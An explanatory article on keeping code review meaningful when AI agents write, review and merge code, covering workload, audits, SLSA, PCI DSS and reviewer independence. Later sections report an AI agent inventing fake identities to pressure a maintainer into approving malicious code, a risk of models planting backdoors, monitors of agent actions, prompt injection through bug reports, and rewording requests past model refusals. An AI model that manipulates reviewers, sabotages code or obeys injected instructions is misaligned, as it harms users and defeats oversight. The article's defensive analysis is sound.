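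The figure may not apply to today's code, either. Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers, whereas Claude now writes most of what the company merges, and a Claude reviewer may miss the same mistakes that Claude missed when writing the code. The company also produced the figure about its own product, and outsiders cannot check it. A more convincing test would show the automated findings to engineers on a random half of changes, then compare the incidents that each half caused.

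### How many hours the reading takes

A team can estimate its reading load from the number of changes it reviews and the time each one takes. If eight engineers submit a total of 16 changes a day, and each change needs one approval and 30 minutes of reading, the team spends eight hours a day reading, or one hour per person. The table applies the 2.09-fold increase that He and colleagues measured, with the same eight people reviewing. All the inputs except that multiplier and the growth in size are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own figures.

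| Scenario | Changes a day | Minutes per change | Hours per person a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 2.09 times the volume, same care | 33.4 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Same volume, reading time grows with size | 33.4 | 52 | 3.6 |
| Same volume, no extra time for review | 33.4 | 14 | 1.0 |

The third row is included because the company's median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Reading time may not rise in exact proportion to length, so 3.6 hours is probably too high, but 2.1 hours may well be too low.

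Reviewers can spend two hours a day on review if managers reduce their other work. If managers plan as though review still takes an hour, each change gets less than half the attention, as in the last row of the table, but every approval is still valid. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as seriously as output, with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

### Ways to reduce the load

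#### Smaller changes

A reviewer can hold a small change in mind and work through its critical cases. In Anthropic's use, its review tool reported an average of 0.5 issues on pull requests under 50 lines and 7.5 on those over 1,000. That is at least one issue per 100 lines in the small pull requests and at most 0.75 in the large ones. Small changes may simply be denser, but the figures don't support the idea that they need little reading.

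Splitting work into parts creates more of it, since each part needs its own description, test run and approval. A reviewer who sees five harmless parts may also never consider what they do together. The requester should link the parts and explain the whole in the first one. It also makes sense for the same person to review all of them.

#### A limit on open agent requests

An agent can start a new change in seconds, so nothing slows Ruth down when Daniel falls behind on reviews. The shop could limit how many agent-written pull requests each developer may have waiting for review. By Little's law, the average number waiting equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average wait in days. If the team of eight can read 16 changes a day and wants an average wait of half a day, it could start with a limit of about eight, or one per engineer. Once Ruth reached her limit, she would have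 to get a change merged or close it before asking the agent for another. Reviewing someone else's change may be the quickest way for her to help clear the queue.

This is the only remedy that directly stops the queue from growing, but it reduces output the most. A team limited to 16 changes a day gives up the other 17 that its agents could have produced. Developers may also bundle several tasks into one pull request to stay under the limit, so the team would need a guideline on pull request size.

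#### Review depth set by risk

A mistake in the refund code costs more than a mistake in a help page, so Daniel should spend more time reviewing changes to the refund code. The next table divides the same 33.4 changes into three levels. The shares and times are again assumptions.

| Risk | Changes a day | Minutes each | Total hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: payments, logins, customer data | 6.7 | 45 | 5.0 |
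| Ordinary | 16.7 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Low: help pages, wording | 10.0 | 5 | 0.8 |

The total is 11.4 hours, or about 1.4 hours per person instead of 2.1. The riskiest changes get 50% more time than before, but ordinary and low-risk changes get less, and some of those will turn out to be risky.

The shop should set the level by what the code can affect, not by how many lines changed. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. The producer shouldn't choose the level, because Ruth could then lower the scrutiny of her own work. It is safer to assign levels to files in advance, much as the shop already assigns code owners, and to let any reviewer raise them.

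Anthropic has taken this approach further. Clinton describes a codebase divided by risk, where some parts require strict human approval and agents can approve changes to others. The company logs each automated approval with the reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards risk. New AI reviewers start in a "shadow mode", in which their comments need human approval, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Letting agents approve changes saves people far more reading than shortening reviews does. But in the automated parts, a second person no longer has to agree before a merge, and people checking the sample can find a bad change only after it has been merged.

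#### Explanations and tests from the requester

Unless Ruth explains why she asked for a change, Daniel has to work it out from the code. The shop could require her to write a few sentences in her own words: what she asked for, which cases she tried, what she is unsure about, and who will maintain the result. For the discount-code fix, she might say she tried a code in lower case, one with a trailing space, and two that differ only in capitals. Daniel can then spend his time looking for cases she left out.

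Writing the explanation takes Ruth perhaps ten minutes per change, which is reasonable to ask of her because she benefits from the agent. This doesn't work if she lets the agent write it, because a fluent summary doesn't show that anyone understood the code. Even an honest explanation can steer Daniel towards the cases Ruth already considered, so on risky changes he should think of at least one case himself before reading hers.

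#### Automated review before human review

If an AI reviewer reports a change's faults before Daniel reads it, the agent can fix the obvious ones first. A guide by Anthropic recommends this order and suggests people concentrate on whether the change does what they intended and whether its risk is acceptable. The guide still requires a person to approve the change, and it limits the AI reviewer to five minor findings.

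A limit like that is useful because somebody has to deal with the findings. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been correct but unimportant, but a person still had to read them. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect, although engineers may not mark the findings they ignore.

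### Whether an automated review makes people read less

An automated review that finds nothing may persuade Daniel that he has nothing to look for. This may have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where automated review spread from 19% to 84% of pull requests while the share with written human comments nearly halved. But the workload doubled over the same period, which could explain the decline by itself. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the decline came from management's decision rather than reviewers' lapses.

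Some teams intend human reviewers to read less. An O'Reilly article describes a process in which agents review first. For most pull requests, the human reviewer then skims for design problems and assumes the agents have checked that the code works. This makes sense only if the agents can reliably tell whether the code works. In the Django experiments described earlier, AI reviewers accepted more than half of the subtly wrong changes.

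Reviewers' habits may matter as much as the tool. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. But in Agarwal and colleagues' own data, the share of merged agent-written changes that had no human review fell. Both findings could be right if more changes now get a human review but each review is more cursory.

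Making reviewers feel accountable for what they approve is a partial remedy. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automated advice. To create that sense of accountability, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor asks the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help, and work on it stops if they can't. A full audit would be excessive for a shop with five developers, but Lena could ask Daniel once a week to explain a change he had approved.

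None of these studies randomly gave some reviewers an automated review and withheld it from others, so its effect on their reading remains uncertain. The shop could run a small two-month trial, choosing at random whether a reviewer sees the AI's findings before or after writing his own, and count the real faults that people report without help. Until it has a result, Daniel should read high-risk changes before opening the AI's review. He will sometimes spend ten minutes on a fault that the AI had already found, but he won't skip a check because the AI reported nothing.

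## Checking the record of past merges

The shop's settings show how its control works today, but an auditor usually has to judge whether it worked over a period in which developers joined and left, agents changed, and somebody may have turned a rule off for an afternoon. Suppose Nadia, an auditor, has to decide in January whether anyone at the shop merged a change alone during the previous year, when its five developers merged about 3,000 changes.

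### Listing and classifying every merge

Nadia should start from the history of the default branch instead of the list of pull requests, because any commit pushed straight to the branch while the rule was off would have no pull request. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) is the rulebook for organisations that handle payment cards. Under it, assessors must likewise pick recent changes and trace each one back to its paperwork.

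She also has to check that the history is complete, since a forced push could have removed commits. The platform's log of updates to the branch should show each new version building on the one before it.

For each change, she records:

1. the author, meaning the account that opened the pull request or pushed the commit
2. the agent, if there was one, from account names, commit messages and session logs
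3. the requester, who may have assigned the task, created the automation or written the issue that started it
4. the approvers whose approvals still stood at the time of the merge
5. the ID of the version each of them approved, and of the version that reached the branch
6. any exemption, with who used it and why

She can then put each change into one of four classes. It is *independently reviewed* if someone outside the producer approved the final version. It is *self-reviewed* if only the producer agreed to that version. This includes a change with no approval and one whose author added a commit after the last approval. It is *exempt* if a written rule let it skip approval and the team met the rule's conditions. An emergency fix that nobody reviewed afterwards therefore counts as self-reviewed. A change is *unknown* if the record doesn't show which class it belongs to.

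Four changes from the shop's year might look like this:

| Change | Author on GitHub | Agent | Requester | Approver of the final version | Exemption | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort order of search results | Copilot | Copilot | Ruth | Daniel | None | Independently reviewed |
| Refund page | Copilot, attributed to Daniel | Copilot | Ruth, through an issue | Ruth | None | Self-reviewed |
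| Delivery prices | Ruth | Claude Code routine | Ruth, plus text from an unidentified sender | Daniel | None | Unknown |
| Payment fix at 2 a.m. | Lena | None | Lena | None; Piotr reviewed it the next day | Emergency | Exempt |

GitHub would have accepted the approvals of the refund page and the delivery prices. Nadia reaches a different conclusion because she checks who shaped each change. Daniel may have sent the extra text about delivery prices himself.

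A script can compare account names and version IDs for all 3,000 changes, and PCI SSC encourages assessors to test everything automatically where they can do so quickly. Finding the real requester takes longer. At ten minutes a change, tracing them all would take Nadia 500 hours, so she will have to trace a sample.

### What a signed record proves

The session logs and approvals that Nadia relies on are more convincing if nobody could have changed them later. SLSA uses two kinds of attestation, which are signed statements of how a version of the code came about and which rules the platform enforced.

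A provenance attestation records details such as who contributed to a version, when it reached the branch and which version came before it. The platform has to create the attestation when the branch changes, so the organization cannot assemble the history just before an audit. A verification summary is a short verdict from someone with enough evidence to judge the version. It lists the repository, the version, the time of the check and the highest SLSA level the version meets.

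SLSA leaves the format of provenance to each platform, so Nadia has to find out whether her platform's provenance includes approvals and whether it identifies the requester. A summary that reports Level 3 shows only that the platform enforced the organisation's chosen rules, which may not have included review. Level 4 requires two-party review, but the specification's list of values for a summary stops at Level 3, apparently by oversight. An organisation can add its own properties to a summary, and could use one to state that it enforced review.

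A signature shows that the holder of a particular key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the platform signs a statement that Daniel's account approved a version at 16:42 on a Friday, Nadia can rely on the account, the version and the time, provided she trusts the platform. She can't tell from the signature whether Daniel read or understood the change, or whether someone else, such as Ruth, used his password to approve it.

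### When a control lapses

Suppose the shop turned on required review on 1 January. On 14 May, Lena turned it off for twenty minutes so that a script could update version numbers, and Ruth merged her own change during that time. Anyone who checked the settings in January or December would have found the rule in place.

SLSA handles this with a continuity rule. The platform tracks each control from a starting version, and if any version reaches the branch while the control is off, tracking has to start again. The shop can therefore claim continuous review only from the first version it merged after Lena turned the rule back on, not for the whole year, even if every other change was approved. SLSA makes no exception for emergencies, so Lena's payment fix would also restart tracking for two-party review, even though the shop's own procedure allowed it.

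Restarting the count leaves Ruth's change in the code. When a control fails, PCI SSC recommends restoring it, finding the cause, dealing with any security problem that arose in the meantime, and preventing a repeat. Here, that means reviewing everything merged during the twenty minutes and giving the script a way to work without turning off the rule.

A summary for the 31 December version would not show Nadia when continuity began. SLSA lists the length of continuity as something summaries might include in future. Until they do, she needs the provenance for the whole year or a log of every edit to the rules. An organization without attestations should export that log regularly, before the platform deletes old entries.

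### What OpenSSF Scorecard measures

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains Scorecard, a tool that automatically checks a project's security practices and scores each from 0 to 10. Two of the checks concern review.

The Code-Review check covers roughly the last 30 commits, less than three working days at the shop's pace. A change passes if it has an approval, or if the person who merged it is not the person who committed it. OpenSSF calls the second case an implicit review. Reviews by bots, including AI reviewers, don't count, because they give no confidence that a second person understands the code.

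Scorecard is more lenient about bots as authors. In OpenSSF's documented scoring, a project loses 3 points if any bot changes went unreviewed, 7 if one human change did, and 10 if several human changes did. If bots made all the recent changes, the check returns no verdict. Later versions may score differently, since one result OpenSSF published lists 0 approved changes out of 27, which suggests a score based on the share of changes approved.

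These rules suit Dependabot better than a coding agent. If Copilot commits a change and Ruth, who asked for it, merges it, the committer and the merger differ, so on a literal reading the check would pass a change that only its producer had seen. If Ruth runs an agent on her laptop, Scorecard attributes the work to her. Leaving bots out of an audit would be worse. OpenSSF points out that an attacker could steal a bot's credentials, or put the bot's name on their own commit if commits are unsigned. Nadia should check the signature before accepting that a change came from a bot.

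The Branch-Protection check scores the current settings in tiers, and a project gets no points for a tier until it has met all the lower ones:

| Score | What the tier adds |
|---|---|
| 3 | No forced pushes, no deletion of the branch |
| 6 | Pull requests, one approval, approval of the latest push, an up-to-date branch |
| 8 | At least one required test or other automated check |
| 9 | Two approvals, code owners |
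| 10 | New commits cancel old approvals, rules bind administrators |

The shop requires only one approval, so it can't score above 8, even though it already cancels old approvals when new commits are added. Another project could score 9 without cancelling them. A project that uses classic branch protection may also score too high when someone without administrator access runs the scan, because Scorecard can't read several of the settings and treats them as met.

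OpenSSF describes the checks as heuristics that produce false positives and false negatives. It scans a million open-source projects every week and publishes the results. For a public project, Nadia could compare a year of weekly scores and notice a rule that was off for two weeks, but the scans would probably miss a lapse of twenty minutes.

### What PCI DSS and NIST require

If the shop's own code handles card payments, Nadia may have to judge it against PCI DSS. Requirement 6.2.3 requires the organisation to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release, either manually or with automated tools. Under requirement 6.2.3.1, a manual reviewer must be someone other than "the originating code author" and must know about code review and secure coding. Management must also approve the change. PCI SSC counts a person as management here if they are formally accountable for releases and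 are neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review takes three people, and Ruth and Daniel could not meet the requirement alone.

The rule about a separate reviewer does not apply to automated reviews, which seems to leave room for an AI reviewer, but other requirements still apply. Authorised parties must approve each change to the live system (6.5.1), and the organisation must separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live (6.5.4). PCI SSC explains that, with roles separated, two people would have to collude to hide something. Small organisations can reach the same goal through extra procedures that keep people accountable. Requirement 8.2.2 allows shared accounts such as "shop-dev" only in exceptional circumstances, and even then every action must be traceable to one person.

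None of these requirements mentions AI authors. If Copilot is "the originating code author", Ruth could argue that she is not the author and may review the code she asked for. Nadia should reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

PCI SSC's *AI Principles* addresses the problem more directly. It says that AI systems may contribute to an approval decision but should not give management-level approvals, because they cannot accept responsibility. It also says they should not run the whole process of creating and deploying software without a human involved. Each system should have its own credentials, and the organisation should log its actions, if possible with the prompts, and hold one person responsible for those actions. The logs would be very useful to an auditor, but the principles are guidance, and nobody fails an assessment for ignoring them. They date from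 2025, according to PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The next version of the standard may go further, since PCI SSC's *Request for Comments* invited suggestions this summer on how the standard could support AI innovation.

NIST, the US standards agency, leaves more to the organisation in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Three controls in the fifth revision bear on review:

- AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the duties that different individuals must perform, and to set access rights that keep them separate.
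- CM-3 requires it to review proposed changes of the kinds it has chosen to control, approve or reject them with security and privacy in mind, and keep records of the decisions.
- CM-5 requires it to define and enforce limits on who may change the system.

None of the three controls explicitly bars an author from approving their own code. An organisation has to create that rule itself by naming writing and approving code as separate duties under AC-5. An optional addition to CM-5 requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes the organisation selects. The controls also don't mention AI authors, so the organisation has to decide whether asking an agent for a change counts as writing it.

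### Sampling merges to test compliance

Nadia can now trace a sample of the 3,000 merges by hand. PCI SSC requires assessors to choose their samples from the complete population, without influence from the organisation they are assessing, and to cover the whole period and every process in use. So she should pick the merges at random herself and check that they include work from Copilot, Devin, automations and developers' laptops.

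Suppose she traces 300 merges and finds no violations, meaning every one was independently reviewed or properly exempt. If the true share of violations were *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is 0.99%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that violations made up less than about 1% of the year's merges. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

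A bound of one per cent still allows for 30 bad merges among the 3,000, and a dishonest developer needs only one. Nadia should therefore examine every exemption, every lapse and every change to the refund code, and rely on the sample for the rest. The bound applies only to the merges as a whole. If only a few of the 300 sampled merges came from Devin, finding no problems in those few is much weaker evidence about Devin's changes.

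She can't set the unknowns aside, because people who avoid review may also leave poor records. If six of the 300 were unknown and she counted them all as violations, the upper bound would rise to almost 4%. She should report the result with and without the unknowns counted as violations.

### Planting defects to test effectiveness

A merge passes Nadia's sample check if Daniel approved the final version, even if he spent only forty seconds reviewing it. To find out whether reviewers catch faults, the shop has to give them changes with faults it already knows about.

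Over a few months, Lena could prepare 40 small changes, each containing one realistic fault that the automated tests miss, and put them in the ordinary review queue. The reviewers should know that faults are sometimes planted, but not when. Lena must close each pull request as soon as someone approves it. As a safeguard, she can set up a required check that blocks every change on her private list of planted faults from merging.

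Suppose reviewers catch 12 of the 40, a detection rate of 30%. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is about 18% to 45%, so the shop can conclude that its reviewers miss more than half of such faults. But if they caught 10 of 40 last year, the shop can't tell whether they have improved. Even 160 planted faults would only narrow the interval to about 23% to 38% at the same detection rate. The result also depends on which faults Lena chose. If she plants only missing checks on user input, she won't learn whether reviewers catch misunderstandings like "Gift5K".

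The two tests can give opposite results, because a shop can review every change without noticing any faults, or have excellent reviewers whom people often bypass. If 99% of changes are reviewed and reviewers catch 30% of faults like the planted ones, about 70.3% of such faults would get through. Reviewing every change would lower that only to 70%, so a shop worried about mistakes should work on how well people review. A shop worried about a dishonest insider has more reason to get the last 1% of changes reviewed, because the insider would choose the route that avoids review.

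### Warning signs in the record

Some patterns deserve a closer look even if the sample is clean:

| Sign | What may have happened | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval within seconds of a large change's last commit | The reviewer did not read it | He had read it already, and the last commit fixed a typo |
| A dozen approvals in ten minutes | The reviewer cleared his queue unread | He read all day and approved at the end |
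| Two developers who approve only each other's work | They have agreed not to look closely | Nobody else knows that code |
| A rule that goes off just before a merge and on again after it | Someone removed the control to get a change in | A planned migration, with a written record |
| Emergency merges during office hours | People use the exemption as a shortcut | The site really was down |
| A reviewer who has not objected to anything for months | He approves by habit | Earlier checks remove most faults |
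| Repeated AI reviews of one version, the last an approval | The requester kept trying until it passed | The earlier runs crashed |
| Agents' names vanish from commits while output stays high | Developers turned off the attribution | The team changed tools |

Nadia should measure the time from the last commit to the approval, which is the longest Daniel can have spent on the final version. A very short gap means he had little time to read it, but he could have spent a three-hour gap reading or doing something else. She should also count only the lines that changed since his previous review.

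If his gaps are often short, she can ask him to explain a few of those changes. She should also check his workload, which PCI SSC recommends monitoring because code review is tiring.

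## What review can show when one organisation controls every identity

Nadia's audit can show that two people at the shop agreed to a change. A customer, or the bank that handles the shop's payments, may worry instead that the shop itself would put something harmful in its code. Helen owns the shop and employs all five developers, so every approval Nadia counts came from someone who works for her. She also pays for the accounts and the AI models, and can have any rule changed.

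### From two accounts to two judgements

GitHub can establish that one account proposed a change and another approved the final version. Before concluding that two independent judgements stand behind the merge, an outsider has to accept four more things:

1. Different people control the two accounts. This depends on who issues accounts, because that person can create a spare one.
2. The review rule was on at the time. This depends on who can edit the ruleset.
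3. The reviewer was free to refuse. This depends on who employs him and can overrule or replace him.
4. The reviewer could have reached a different conclusion. If both parties are AI models, this depends partly on who supplies them, because models can make the same mistakes even when nobody is cheating.

These conditions matter because an approval is evidence that a change is sound only if harmful changes are less likely to be approved than sound ones. Suppose an outsider believes that 1 in 100 of the shop's changes hides something harmful, and a reviewer approves 95% of sound changes and 30% of harmful ones. An approval then lowers the outsider's estimate of the risk to about 0.3%. But if the person who wants the harmful changes also controls the reviewer, the reviewer approves all of them, and the estimate stays at about 1%.

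Independence therefore depends on whom the outsider suspects. A second agent doesn't limit Ruth if she instructs it. If Lena writes the agent's instructions and Ruth can't edit them, its approval limits Ruth but not Lena. Requiring Daniel's approval also limits Ruth, and although Lena can bypass that approval, she can't force him to give it. None of this limits Helen, who could order Daniel to approve a change or find someone else who will. An outside firm can refuse Helen more easily than an employee can, although she can end its contract. A reviewer is independent of the shop only if Helen can neither dismiss nor bypass them.

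### The Sybil problem

John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the general problem in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. The paper is about networks that protect data by keeping copies on several computers. If one party runs all those computers under different names, the copies offer no protection against that party.

Douceur asked how a participant could detect one party posing as several without an authority to vouch for each identity. The participant could set every identity a demanding task at the same moment, since one computer posing as ten would have to do ten computers' work. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant could still pass as ten. If the tests happened at different times, that party could reuse the same resources and pass as any number. Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails once the attacker controls enough members. Douceur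 concluded that without a central authority, one party can always present several identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

Detailed comments from a second reviewer used to be rough evidence that a second person had taken part, because they took hours to write. Agents can now write such comments in minutes, so a long discussion between two accounts is much weaker evidence that two people took part. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent invented several online identities to press an open-source maintainer to approve its malicious code, but the maintainer refused (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

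The shop is its own central authority. It knows that it gave one account to Ruth and another to Daniel, which solves Douceur's problem for Helen when she worries about her staff. It doesn't help a customer who worries about Helen, because the customer then suspects the same authority that vouches for the identities.

SLSA has the same limit by design. The process for creating a new version is "determined solely by that repository's owner", who also decides what the software is for. The organisation chooses its own trusted persons. It may also host the platform, in which case the attestations are its own statements about its conduct. If Helen intends to overcharge her customers, two trusted persons can write and approve the code to do it and still meet every requirement of Level 4.

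### Which controls stop which threats

| Threat | Approval by a colleague | Limits on accounts and rule changes | A check outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Stops the mistakes that the colleague notices | Have little effect, since the mistake arrives by a permitted route | Can catch a mistake that everyone at the shop shares |
| Malicious employee | Stops him unless the colleague misses the harm or joins in | Stop him from approving through a second account | Matters most if he has recruited a colleague |
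| Compromised agent account | Stops the intruder's change if the colleague notices the harm | Stop the intruder from approving or pushing to the default branch | Helps with the clean-up, if the intruder cannot reach the outside log |
| Administrator | Does not stop her, since she can turn the rule off | Stop her only if a rule change needs a second person | Exposes the change, if she cannot reach the outside log |
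| Leadership | Stops only what employees refuse to do | Do not stop leadership, which appoints the administrators | Can stop or expose leadership, if leadership cannot remove the check |

The shop can deal with the administrator more easily than the table may suggest, by splitting the login. Lena could keep the password to a separate administrator account, while Amira keeps the recovery codes and the hardware key that the login also needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this two-key arrangement. Lena's ordinary account would lose its administrator rights but could stay on the bypass list, so she could still use it to merge emergency fixes. Every edit to the rules would then take two people, which is a small burden because the rules rarely change. SLSA similarly recommends that the platform require an administrator and at least one other trusted person to remove code from a repository's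 history.

No arrangement of the shop's own accounts stops Helen, because she can order Lena and Amira to log in together.

### Whether an offender still needs an accomplice

Internal review is still useful when one organisation controls every identity. Every internal control depends on the organisation that runs it, but separation of duties deters individuals because an offender has to recruit an accomplice.

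Asking a colleague to join in is riskier than it may seem. Suppose each of Ruth's four colleagues has a 5% chance of joining in, a 50% chance of reporting her, and a 45% chance of refusing but keeping quiet. If she asks them one at a time until somebody agrees or reports her, she finds an accomplice about 9% of the time and is reported about 87% of the time. An accomplice may also change his mind later and report her.

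This risk almost disappears when the second party is another agent that Ruth runs. The agent may refuse, because developers train their models to turn down some harmful requests. But Ruth can reword the request, conceal its purpose or switch to another model, and nobody else learns that she tried. The agent would report her only if she had set it up to do so.

Getting a change approved becomes somewhat harder for Ruth again if Lena controls the reviewing agent. Ruth can't recruit it, so she has to deceive it, and each failed attempt leaves a record for Lena to read. Lena should store the verdicts where Ruth can't edit them and limit how often anyone can rerun a review of the same version. Even then, Ruth could try different wordings on her own copy of the same model, which she can't do with Daniel, and submit only a version that the copy accepted.

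Agents also weaken a restraint on leadership that comes from employees rather than platform rules. Before agents, Helen would have needed one developer to write code that overcharged customers and another to approve it. Either could have refused, resigned or told a journalist. If agents write, review and merge the code, she may need only one cooperative administrator. The shop's records would contain as many approvals as before, but fewer people would have had the chance to object.

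### A sole developer with several agents

Tomas maintains a currency-conversion library that the shop uses. He works alone with three agents, which write, test and review the code. He wrote all their instructions, and anyone who steals his credentials gains control of all three. Tomas and his agents therefore count as one identity when the aim is to stop one person from acting alone.

Tomas's own reading still protects users from his agents. If a stranger hides an instruction in a bug report and the writing agent obeys it, he may notice before he merges. His approval is independent of the stranger's request, though not of his own, because he is part of the producer. This protection requires that the agents can't merge without him, so he could keep the merge credential on a hardware key that he has to touch.

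Tomas would be accurate in claiming "three reviews per change", but he would mislead most readers. It would be better to say that one person maintains the library, AI tools review it, and nobody else approves changes. He can also set required approvals to zero, as agentteamland does.

He could also trade reviews with another sole maintainer, with each checking the other's changes to the files where a hidden fault would do the most damage. This might take each of them an hour a week. It wouldn't reach SLSA Level 4, but it would cover the changes an attacker would most like to make.

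The shop can supply a second judgement itself. Ruth can propose each update to the library in a pull request and Daniel can read what changed, instead of the shop accepting every new version automatically. Neither works for Tomas. The reading takes time, so a shop that uses hundreds of libraries could do it for only a few. A library that handles prices is a sensible place to start.

### A vendor that supplies the agent, the reviewer and the platform

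If the shop lets Copilot write a change and counts Copilot's approval, GitHub supplies the author, the reviewer and the record of what they did. Using a different model for the review wouldn't change this, because GitHub would still run the reviewer and write its basic instructions.

GitHub has little reason to sabotage a shop's discount codes, and the shop already trusted it to store its code. The new danger is a failure that affects all three roles together. An intruder who gained control of GitHub's agent systems might write a change, approve it and leave a record with nothing unusual in it. A milder problem is that GitHub has a conflict of interest, because it sells both the agent and the review and makes its own estimate of how many faults the review catches.

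Daniel's approval reduces this dependence more than any setting does, because GitHub neither employs nor instructs him. The shop can also run its most important tests on its own machines, or buy its AI review from another company.

In Git, the system GitHub uses to track versions, each version's ID depends on the versions before it, so a developer with an earlier copy of the repository would notice if someone rewrote the history. GitHub stores approvals separately from that history. To protect the record, the shop should include approvals when it exports the log of rule changes, and keep both somewhere GitHub doesn't control.

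### An AI laboratory whose model reviews its own code

Anthropic combines more of these roles than the shop does. It trains both the model that writes most of its code and the model that reviews that code, and it employs the people who can overrule both. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code it merges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*.

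Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered a danger beyond ordinary bugs: that a model might sabotage the company from within, for example by planting backdoors in code to help future models with harmful goals. Anthropic thought serious harm was very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. The company's case that its models are safe therefore depends partly on how closely people read the code Claude writes.

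#### Automated review and monitoring

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request reviews under "Blocking interventions", alongside measures such as confining agents to restricted environments. According to thezvi's commentary on the document, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewer currently runs on Claude Opus 4.8. In the same commentary, thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the company's code reviews. That inference is plausible given the volume, though Anthropic's deputy security chief has described parts of the codebase where a person must still approve changes.

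A Claude reviewer can act as a check on an individual engineer if another team controls the reviewer's instructions. It is less convincing as a check on Claude itself. Even if a different Claude model wrote the code, the same company trained both models, and a flaw in its training methods could give both the same harmful tendency.

Anthropic also monitors what its agents do before and after they act. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Human reviewers saw about 50 high-priority cases a week, or roughly 220 that month, and automated systems had largely selected them. If those systems overlooked a kind of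 sabotage, the reviewers would be unlikely to see it.

#### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also had Claude review part of the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

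Claude's review began by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It judged the section candid and largely faithful, but said that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, when Anthropic could have published an abstract version.

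Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them. It said the first two would have deserved more detailed treatment if there had been more time, but it published the report anyway. Claude was like a pull request reviewer who can comment but can't block the merge.

The criticisms are evidence that the review was more than a formality, since they gave readers reasons to doubt the report. But they can't establish independence, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its task, and decided what it could read and whether to print its answer. A reader who sees one review also can't tell whether there were other runs. The same problem arises when Ruth reruns her own reviewer until it approves.

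#### METR's outside reviews

Anthropic has also used outside reviewers, chiefly METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. It has done so since at least October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

METR has found important weaknesses in Anthropic's reports even when it agreed with their conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found that several supporting claims were weak without further analysis, and it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In a separate review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026)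 accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that remained until an outsider read the report.

The terms of these reviews affect how much they can show. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions. These reviewers were much more independent than Claude, but Claude had seen Slack messages and code that they had not.

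The next review narrowed that gap. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress due to automation, by then. Anthropic held that its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Because a company has an obvious interest in the answer to that question, an outside judgement is worth more here than on most points.

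None of this is independent code review. METR assessed arguments about risk, so its agreement doesn't show that anyone outside the producer read a particular change. The November review also appeared nearly four months after the date it covers, and the company had merged much more code by then. Outsiders could learn more about code review if an evaluator such as METR drew its own random sample of Anthropic's merges, traced who had read them, and planted faults to see how many the reviewers caught. Nadia and Lena would run the same tests at the shop, but here someone Anthropic doesn't employ would choose the sample and the faults.

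### What an outside party can add

| Remedy | What it adds | Access it needs | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewer with a veto | A judgement from outside the company before a merge | The code and enough context to judge it | Administrators who can remove the reviewer from the rules |
| Signing key held outside | A release that users' systems reject without an outsider's signature | The release, and the code if the holder is to judge it | Whoever controls the software that checks signatures |
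| Published attestations | A record that is hard to alter once others have copies | No access to internal systems | Whoever runs the platform that issues them |
| Independent audit | A check on past merges and changes to the rules | Logs, accounts and staff | The client, if it chooses the auditor and the scope |
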